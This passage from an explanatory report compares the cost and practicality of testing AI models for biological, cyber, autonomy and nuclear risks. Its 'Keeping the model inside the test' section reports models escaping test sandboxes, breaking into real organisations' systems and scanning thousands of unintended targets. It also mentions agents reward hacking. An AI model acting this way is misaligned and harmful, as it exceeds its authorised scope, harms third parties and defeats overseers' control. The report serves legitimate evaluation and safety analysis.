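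| Cost or time | $1.9 million; about 23,900 participant-hours | No figure given | At most about 1,240 participant-hours |

The last figure is a rough estimate, the product of the time limit for each task, the number of tasks and the number of people who did each one. By this estimate, the on-screen study used about a twentieth as much of participants' time as Active Site did, and it needed no laboratory. Even at $100 an hour, the participants would have cost about $124,000.

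The cheap on-screen study can't replace the expensive laboratory trial. Both used much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but the improvement was about 3.4 times on screen, and the best estimate in the laboratory was 1.4 times. Even the top of the laboratory interval, 2.62, is below the on-screen figure. The comparison is loose because the tasks were so different, and the on-screen result depends heavily on ten people, who gave nearly 400 answers in total. But a company with only the on-screen result could easily have overestimated how much its model would help a beginner in the laboratory.

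One possible reason for the gap is that a laboratory task takes more than a good answer on a screen. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show good technique. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices cannot tell when a model is wrong.

A newer analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), reviewed the transcripts of the Active Site participants for SecureBio and RAND. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back. It also shows that AI advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, Active Site's result may already be too reassuring. But better advice may not lead to more successes at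 the bench, and only another trial could show whether it does.

The transcripts had been expensive to collect, but the new analysis needed no laboratory. One advantage of expensive trials is that researchers can later use their records to answer questions nobody was asking when the trials were run.

### Why experts are harder to test than novices

All three studies tested novices, but the threats that worry developers most now include an expert using AI to design something new. OpenAI tested this for Astra only on a computer. A wet-lab trial with experts would be the natural way to test this threat, but Righetti expects it to be substantially harder to run than a trial with novices.

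Laboratory trials are expensive partly because experts are hard to recruit. A university town has thousands of students who have never worked in a laboratory, but few virologists who can leave their jobs for eight weeks. To detect a rise in experts' success rate from 50% to 70%, a trial would need about 90 experts per group, or 180 in total. That is five times as many as the 36 virologists SecureBio recruited for VCT, and each would have to give weeks of work. The same few experts also write and judge the questions for other biology tests.

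Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do. Some are three years out of a doctorate and others have run a virology laboratory for twenty, so if chance puts more of the veterans in one group, the comparison becomes less reliable. One possible remedy is to have each expert work both with AI and without it, as the ten non-scientists in the on-screen study did, so that each serves as their own comparison. This reduces the number of people needed, but it requires two tasks of equal difficulty, and experts may use in the second what they learned in the first.

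Success is also harder to judge in expert work. Active Site could check a novice's sample against a known standard because other people had done the same procedure many times, but a new design has no such standard. The judges have to be experts too, and they may disagree. The work may also be dangerous in a way that a beginner's exercise with harmless materials is not, so it requires closer oversight, and ethics boards should refuse to approve some of it.

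These difficulties push trials towards novices, who are the easiest people to study. Results for novices may not carry over to experts, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer that a novice would lose a week to. Experts could therefore gain dangerous help from a model well before novices do, and reassuring results from novice trials would not reveal it.

The same pressure affects which domains get tested. Active Site sees room to extend its method to other skills, including chemical synthesis. But its team, task designs and data on how often novices succeed without AI all come from biology, so its second biology trial should be easier and cheaper than anyone's first in chemistry. The count of Astra's tests includes none in chemistry, and trials of this kind are unlikely to change that soon.

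### Trials and release dates

Even a fully staffed and funded trial would be hard to finish in time to inform a decision about releasing a model. Righetti says that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. Eight weeks of laboratory sessions would not fit in that time, even without the year of preparation.

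Models also change while a trial is running. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, and participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. The result therefore reflects a changing mix of models and is weak evidence about any one of them. Hong and colleagues' paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 that same month.

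Righetti accepts that it isn't feasible to run a trial for every release. He proposes trials about twice a year, each covering several models at once, to check whether the benchmarks that companies run at every release mean what people think they mean. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a similar combination but would start with the trials. They want one or more large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps, and then automated tests of those points that anyone can run on each new model.

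Either plan needs a stable relation between results on the cheap test and the expensive one, and there is very little evidence so far to base it on. Mid-2025 provides one pair of results: models scored above most experts on VCT, and the trial found no clear uplift. Nobody can yet say how much more a novice would achieve in the laboratory if scores on the cheap test rose by another ten points, and finding out would take several more trials with different models.

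Twice-yearly trials also assume that a company can act on a bad result after release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when a later trial shows more uplift than expected, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. If anyone can download the model's weights, the company can't call back the copies. Righetti makes this point and adds that the plan also fails if the danger between two trials is too great to accept. Even for a closed model, the plan works only if the stronger safeguards already exist. Recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so he wants companies to have such safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

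Active Site has said it will repeat its trial as models and users improve. No wet-lab trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by early November 2026, so the best laboratory evidence concerns models that are more than a year old.

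## What does it cost to test for cyber attack and autonomous behaviour?

Testers can repeat a cyber evaluation within weeks, far sooner than Active Site could repeat its laboratory trial. UK AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in May it published results for a newer version of the model on the same simulated attack.

### Why cyber tests are cheap to repeat

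Cyber tests target software, so testers can let a model damage one copy, then delete that copy and start again with a clean one. They don't have to recruit volunteers or equip a laboratory.

A program can usually check the result as well. In a capture-the-flag task, the testers hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on a machine that the model has to break into, and the model succeeds if it returns the flag. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Programs scored the two cyber benchmarks by looking for the flag or counting completed steps, but the medical and general exam questions needed a second AI model to judge the answers.

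Evaluators choose what to test partly by how easy it is to score. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Rein explains why METR, where he is a researcher, uses mostly software tasks. He says METR worries most about threats that depend on skill in software, cyber attack and AI research, and that developers put much of their effort into those skills. But he also says that code is much easier to check automatically than, say, creative fiction, and that METR's staff are software engineers. The last two reasons would push an evaluator towards software even if the greater risk lay elsewhere.

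Apart from staff time, rerunning a test costs little more than the computing it uses. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the cost of an attempt, limited to 50 million tokens, at about $10 on average and under $60 at most. Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra, ran its own tasks for the same study with a limit of 1,000 steps per attempt. Its average cost ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

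McFadyen and colleagues used 71 of UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, testing one model this way would cost about $3,550, excluding staff costs. The $10 figure is based on models released up to November 2025, so testing a newer, more expensive model could cost several times as much. The total would still be about 1% or less of the price of the Active Site trial.

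### A simulated attack on a company network

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, but a real attack takes many steps across several machines. To imitate one, UK AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network that a model can attack). The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around a company's network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

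Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. UK AISI doesn't give a price in dollars, but a capture-the-flag attempt that used all of its 50 million tokens cost less than $60. At the same prices, an attempt on the range would cost less than $120, and all ten less than $1,200. Mythos Preview may well cost more per token than the models behind the $60 figure.

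Ten attempts is a small sample for such a cheap test. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would put the newer one at least that far ahead about 18% of the time. The formula used to size laboratory trials gives about 40 attempts per version to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one, which would cost under $5,000 per version at the prices above. A wet-lab trial would need 40 people in each group to detect the same difference. The newer version is probably better, because it also finished UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

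UK AISI had only those two ranges in May, and its reports don't give the cost of building them. Neither range has defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. In April UK AISI concluded that ranges without defences would no longer be hard enough to distinguish between the best models, so it is developing new ones with features such as active monitoring and real-time incident response. The new ranges also have to stay stable through very long attempts. Reusing a range therefore saves money only until models can finish it, and then engineers have to build another.

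The shorter tasks have nearly reached that point. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks, a twentieth of the budget in the earlier study, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate how long a task the best models can manage.

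### Why longer attempts are getting expensive

Until late 2025, extra computing rarely changed the result of a cyber test, because models got stuck early and stayed stuck. UK AISI and Irregular found that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on the 71 cyber tasks, and all ten models' scores were still rising at the 50-million limit, so even those scores understate what the models can do.

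UK AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks, and each doubling of the budget adds b percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. If the pattern held, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. At $1.20 per million tokens, the highest rate for a full-length attempt in UK AISI's study, each attempt would cost $1,500, and five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $530,000. The curve has to flatten eventually, and a model can't solve some tasks at any budget, but evaluators can't tell where the curve flattens without paying for the long attempts.

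Many testers stop runs early to limit spending. joelbkr's Substack post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes a machine-learning benchmark on which agents spend at most a few dollars per task, though a person would need a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars. joelbkr accepts that limiting the budget is reasonable because many attempts at many tasks quickly get expensive. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain more from large budgets, so a small fixed budget tends to most understate the abilities of the newest models, the ones a company is deciding whether to release.

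Larger token budgets don't always help much. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget to 30 million tokens raised the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Irregular proposes that evaluators look at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway. Evaluators can avoid waste by choosing the budget where the cost per success is lowest. But a well-funded government could spend well beyond that budget, so evaluators worried about such an attacker have to test beyond it too.

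### Paying people to set the standard

Tests of autonomous work have a further expense, because the best-known measure, METR's time horizon, requires knowing how long human experts take to do the tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. These people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR's recruitment notice for this kind of work, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, the 2,529 hours would have cost about $253,000 without bonuses and $632,000 with maximum bonuses, not counting the cost of recruiting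 people and checking their work.

Much of that time produced no usable measurement, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts. On the two sets that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

Timing people on longer tasks costs more. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. Getting three successful timings for each of those 26 would take about 2,500 hours of work if the tasks averaged 16 hours and half the attempts failed. That is nearly as much as all the timing that Kwa and colleagues reported, and it would cost $250,000 to $625,000.

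A large AI developer could pay that easily, and perhaps METR could too. Finding the people is probably harder, because each needs to be a skilled engineer who can spend two working days on one task, with an even chance of failing. METR's notice asked contractors for at least 16 hours, enough for one such task. UK AISI also lacks human times for many of its cyber tasks. It timed experts on just over a third of the shorter ones and has only a few human times for the six longest.

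METR now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with its current tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and says that METR must design longer tasks. Timing one person on a month-long task, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours, would cost $16,700 at the basic rate. If half the attempts failed, getting three successful timings would cost about $100,000 per task.

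Running the models is cheaper, but it still takes staff time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. In theory the runs should take about a day, but in practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up access to the model, choose the software that gives it tools, restart runs that break, and check for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR says its capacity is limited and it can't promise to cover every notable model. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

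METR's tracker doesn't give the cost of computing. Redwood Research, another non-profit, estimates that the best models complete tasks at the limit of their time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. By that ratio, a 16-hour task that costs $1,600 in contractors' pay would cost about $48 in computing. At that rate, 1,000 runs would cost $48,000, though most of METR's tasks are much shorter. Failed attempts at the longest tasks could cost more than the ratio suggests, but staff time seems to limit testing more than computing does.

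Automatic scoring is cheap, but it favours tidy tasks with clear answers, so agents' scores may overstate how well they would do in messier real work. METR found that agents do substantially worse when scored on the overall quality of their work than when a program checks it.

### Keeping the model inside the test

In July 2026 cyber tests did damage, whereas for years their main risk had been a misleading score. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began to review its own tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations.

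Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six runs took place in or through a test environment run by Irregular, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. On 4 August UK AISI reported a separate incident in its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

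Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An evaluator who makes ten attempts would almost certainly not see a failure that rare, but one who makes hundreds of thousands should expect it. The low price of each attempt made it possible to run enough of them for these accidents to happen.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better network settings would not fix that, so the company also added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and searched the records of recent ones for escapes.

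Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations after a brief pause. External ones took longer, and Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed them after several weeks, at most 39 days counting from 23 July. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, where models train by trial and reward, and some were still shut at the end of August. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some of its own model work over safety concerns.

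Outside evaluators now have more to do before and during a test. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- run the test in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation
- have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close human supervision
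- confirm that someone could in principle solve the task
- tell the model which targets and actions are off limits
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds

Confirming that a task is solvable matters because a model with no legitimate way to finish may look for an illegitimate one. In one of the July incidents, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others. Human baselines have a second use here, since a person who completes a task shows that it is solvable, but the longest tasks have the fewest baselines.

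Telling the model what is off limits costs almost nothing and seems to work. Astra's malicious actions in UK AISI's simulated exercises almost disappeared when its instructions ruled out the internet. But testers can't do this when they want to know how a model behaves without stated limits. Anthropic's earlier testing had given no warning of behaviour this serious, so it has since added a pre-release test that deliberately breaks two of its own rules. The test is a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no legitimate solution.

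Anthropic has not said what these measures cost. Continuous monitoring adds computing to every run and needs a person ready to respond. The checks before testing take about as much work for ten attempts as for ten thousand, so they burden small evaluators most. An evaluator that can't meet the conditions may lose access to the models that most need outside testing. The field also depends on a few firms. Irregular has tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI and has worked with UK AISI, so a fault in its systems can interrupt testing for several organisations. Anthropic has asked METR for an independent review of the incidents, which adds to the work of an evaluator that already has to skip some models.

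### The price of one more test

The table compares the cost of running an existing test on one more model. The cyber and autonomy figures cover only computing costs and are estimated from the prices above.

| | Cyber: 71 short tasks | Cyber: The Last Ones | Autonomy: METR's suite | Biology: Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeat | 355 attempts | 10 attempts | About 1,000 attempts | About 150 participants |
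| Cost of one repeat | About $3,550 | Under $1,200 | Unknown, perhaps under $50,000 | Unknown; the first trial cost $1.9 million |
| Time for one repeat | Unknown | Unknown | At least 1–2 weeks | Eight weeks in the laboratory |
| Cost of creating the test | Unknown | Unknown | About $250,000–$630,000 for human times; the rest unknown | Included in the $1.9 million |
| Cost of new containment measures | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable |

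The $1.9 million spent on one wet-lab trial would buy the computing for more than 500 reruns of the 71 cyber tasks. Including salaries and containment would greatly reduce that number, but the cyber tests would still be cheaper. An institute that divided its money equally between cyber and biology would publish far more cyber results, even if it thought the two risks were equally large.

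## Why can so few people test for nuclear and radiological risk?

Private evaluators could do little more nuclear testing even if they had more money. A few hundred questions about weapon design would probably cost no more to write than SecureBio's virology set, but US law controls who may know the correct answers and which computers may hold them. Outsiders can do only the unclassified part of the testing unless the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, involves them.

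### Information that is secret from the start

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Restricted Data, the US legal category for information on the design and production of nuclear weapons, needs no such decision. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, this information is classified from the moment it exists, whether it comes from a government laboratory, a company or a student. The doctrine is usually called "born secret".

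In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and officials and wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy sued to stop it, conceding that the underlying science was public but arguing that Morland had put together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A court granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar information appeared in print elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the department's argument.

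The same doctrine blocks anyone who wants to test a model privately. A useful test must cover more than public facts, because a model that only repeats those adds little danger. To score the test, the evaluator needs the correct answers, which the government can give only to people with a clearance and a specific need to know. An evaluator who works them out from public sources may create Restricted Data without an authorised place to keep it. A cleared physicist can't mark the model's answers for an uncleared evaluator, because confirming that an answer is right would disclose the secret.

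Criminal penalties apply only to someone who communicates, receives or tampers with Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe the data will be used to do so. A careful evaluator might never meet that condition. But according to Zhang and Henderson, the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed a "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could do harm. The government can also seek a court order against anyone who is about to break the law. Few private organisations would accept that legal risk for a benchmark.

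Developers face the same law. Zhang and Henderson think a model that gives instructions for a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. They also think a company's warnings about nuclear risk could help to show that it had reason to expect harm. If they are right, the law gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly, because a test that finds something produces both the secret information and evidence that the company knew of the risk.

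Zhang and Henderson suggest that if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the weights themselves might be born secret. They want the government to set clear thresholds and a standard way to request an evaluation, because informal conversations with officials might work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms involving nuclear and other weapons, but Zhang and Henderson think federal law may override the nuclear part of such a bill.

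### Why the model has to go to the expert

The Department of Energy has its own two clearances, Q and L. An L clearance gives access only to the lowest level of Restricted Data, called Confidential, so anyone working with Secret or Top Secret weapons information needs a Q. Applicants must be sponsored by the department or one of its contractors, and ordinarily must be US citizens. Investigators then examine their background, including their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. The process usually takes months, and longer for someone who has lived abroad or has close foreign relatives.

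A tester who applies for a security clearance when a new model appears will get it too late to inform the model's release. Tests for nuclear risk therefore depend on people who already hold a Q clearance, most of whom work for NNSA or its laboratories.

Even cleared experts can't question an ordinary chatbot about their work. Their questions could contain Restricted Data, and typing them into a public service would send it to a company's servers. A correct answer could also be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it, and the company's logs would keep a copy that uncleared engineers could read. The developer therefore has to supply a copy of the model to run on a secure government system, where the questions and answers stay and officials decide what may leave.

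The secure system also needs the right approval. Secret and Top Secret are levels of sensitivity, while Restricted Data is a separate category with its own rules, so a cloud service approved for Top Secret intelligence isn't automatically approved for weapon designs. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, that it called the first with enterprise authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data. An NNSA spokesperson said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that this type of data is unique to the agency's mission. NNSA plans to use the cloud for engineering, simulation and data analysis. The agency did not mention testing commercial models for misuse, though the cloud might be able to host such tests.

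Testing is also difficult because a new version of a leading model can appear within months, and every version that NNSA wants to test has to be installed in the secure environment. Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, told an Amazon conference that the agency could no longer work with procurement cycles of five to seven years, because industry now sets the pace in AI.

### How OpenAI moved nuclear risk off its main list

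OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities, published in beta in 2023, grouped nuclear and radiological threats with chemical and biological ones in a single tracked category. Without access to classified information, the company could test only the unclassified part of the nuclear and radiological risk, a limit it acknowledged in the December 2024 system card for its o1 model.

Unclassified tests can still be useful, because a model that does badly on published nuclear engineering is unlikely to be much help with the secret parts. A good result is ambiguous, because the model may know only the textbooks, or it may be able to reason from them to things that no textbook contains. Biology has a similar problem with saturated benchmarks, but there an outsider can at least commission harder questions.

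In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to put o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, the people who could have asked those harder questions. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that some of the work would aim to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on AI safety. OpenAI would therefore have cleared staff and a model inside a weapons laboratory, two of the things a classified test requires. But the agreement was about using AI in the laboratories' work, and OpenAI did not present it as a way to test how much its models could help someone build a bomb.

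OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which replaced the beta version, moved nuclear and radiological risk from a tracked category to a "research category". OpenAI measures tracked capabilities for every major release and prepares safeguards in advance. For research categories, it promises only to work on threat models and tests, and to share summaries when it can.

A capability has to meet five conditions to be tracked:

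- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm
- OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- the harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools available in 2021
- the harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy

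OpenAI does not say which condition nuclear risk failed. A nuclear explosion would clearly meet the conditions that the harm be severe and that it be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI could have doubted that the risk was plausible or net new, because a would-be bomb-maker still lacks the material. But the framework describes research categories as areas that either need more work before OpenAI can measure them rigorously or matter mainly because they could weaken safeguards elsewhere. Nuclear weapons fit only the first description, so the problem was probably measurement, at least in part.

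Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense for a company that has to act on test results, since a threshold nobody can measure will never trigger anything. But it also means that even a large risk can drop off the main list because the law stops the company from testing for it. The remedy depends on the reason for the omission. If the pathway is implausible, OpenAI can leave nuclear risk off the list, but if the tests are missing, it needs a government partner to run them.

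*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary that criticises much else in the revision, accepts the change as reasonable prioritisation because biology is by far the largest of the four threats. After a worrying nuclear finding, OpenAI would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". OpenAI's later governance framework kept nuclear risk off the list of capability levels.

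Anthropic's system cards changed in a similar way. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its contents list. By July, the weapons thresholds in the card for Claude Opus 5 covered only chemical and biological weapons. The earlier heading is weak evidence of testing, but under the new thresholds a nuclear result would no longer count towards a formal level at Anthropic either.

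### How Anthropic and NNSA built a filter without sharing secrets

Anthropic began working with NNSA in April 2024, before OpenAI published the o1 card. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA was red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the findings.

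The pilot avoided the legal problem by having people who already knew the secrets do the testing, but this made the testing slower. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and NNSA was still testing it that winter, so at least some of the work came too late to inform the release decision. Anthropic and NNSA used the red-teaming to shape safeguards on later models.

In August 2025, NNSA and Anthropic announced the result of their work, a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. A classifier is an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge of what makes a conversation dangerous, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' private conversations, which would have been the obvious material for checking the classifier.

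As Anthropic describes the process, NNSA drew on a year of red-teaming to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They then used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. NNSA checked the labels and sent back comments, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. The process did not require NNSA to read real users' conversations or to tell Anthropic why a particular sign was worrying.

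The final test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% correctly overall.

Those three figures imply the test's approximate makeup. If every error was a missed worrying prompt, and the classifier missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the prompts were worrying. For a test of about 315 prompts, that is roughly 230 worrying ones, of which the classifier missed about 12, and 85 harmless ones.

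### What the filter's scores leave open

Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5% of such prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 85. A small error rate matters a great deal in real use because almost everyone asking about nuclear physics is innocent. If 10 of 100,000 nuclear conversations came from someone trying to build a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in a hundred would be genuine.

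When news from the Middle East led many real users to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic found that a second step, which summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. It also reported that the classifier had caught test prompts from its own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running. This was a useful check because the prompts were not written to test the classifier, but they were deliberately worrying, which probably made them easier to spot than a patient attacker's.

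The detection rate has a similar weakness. With only about 230 worrying prompts, sampling error alone gives a range of about 91% to 97%, and that assumes real attackers write like the artificial prompts. Both the prompts and the classifier's warning signs came from NNSA's examples, so the test mostly shows that Anthropic followed NNSA's guidance accurately. It can't show how the classifier would handle someone who spreads a project over dozens of dull engineering questions. The classifier's warning signs also exclude any that NNSA considered too secret to share, and Anthropic has no way of knowing what those are.

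A filter's score also doesn't measure how dangerous the model behind it is. The classifier would get the same score whether Claude could give a bomb-maker excellent help or none. Only the red-teaming provides evidence about this, and its results are secret.

Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies building the most advanced models. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop shared threat models, tests and safeguards with help from specialists in nuclear security and disarmament. The forum will publish material about nuclear risks only after expert review, since a paper could reveal useful information or draw attention to a weak point. The workstream's page lists one news item, an August 2025 Axios article about the classifier, though member companies may have learned more in private.

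The forum can help a company copy a filter, which an Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop would be easy. The red-teaming is much harder to copy because a private industry body can't give its members Restricted Data, so each company would need its own arrangement with NNSA.

### After the order to drop Claude

The partnership depended on relations between one company and the US government, and in early 2026 those relations broke down over a separate issue. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it to fire weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that President Trump ordered every US agency to stop using the company's technology on 27 February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply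 chain risk, which could prevent military contractors from working with it.

Agencies had six months to phase out Claude. A week after the order, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson did not mention the classifier or the red-teaming.

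That appears to be NNSA's latest public statement on the partnership. Other parts of the government later took different approaches. On 26 March, according to the Arms Control Association, a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its lawsuit against the Defense Department. In June a US official said that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, as NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* reported. Relations had improved by then, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes them worsening again the same month. The cyber security work shows that the February order did not exclude Anthropic from all classified work, but we can infer little from it about nuclear testing, which belongs to a different agency.

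Anthropic listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the Department of Energy in a post about the Genesis Mission, a government programme for AI in science that began in November 2025. In the same post, it said it hoped to expand the relationship. "Past projects" could just mean that the two had finished building the classifier.

Anthropic runs the classifier on its own systems and doesn't need NNSA to keep it running. Without the agency, however, nobody with the right knowledge can tell Anthropic whether the warning signs are still the right ones, or whether a newer Claude model can do things that Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't. A company that lost a cyber evaluator could hire another, but nuclear testing has no private substitute. A few allied governments have their own weapons specialists, but a company can't simply hire them.

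The same dispute brought OpenAI closer to the government. Just after the order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would work with the Pentagon to deploy models on the department's classified network. By autumn 2026 OpenAI therefore had better-established access to classified systems than Anthropic, but had published no nuclear result that drew on it. Access to a secure network helps only if someone there is assigned to test the model for nuclear misuse.

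### Does a chatbot matter if the bomb-maker has no uranium?

Some people doubt that this testing is worth the effort. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which a chatbot cannot supply. Two past cases also give this view some support. An undergraduate produced a weapon design on paper half a century ago, and a magazine article explained the hydrogen bomb, but neither led to a weapon in private hands. If a determined student could already find good information, a model that provides it faster changes little.

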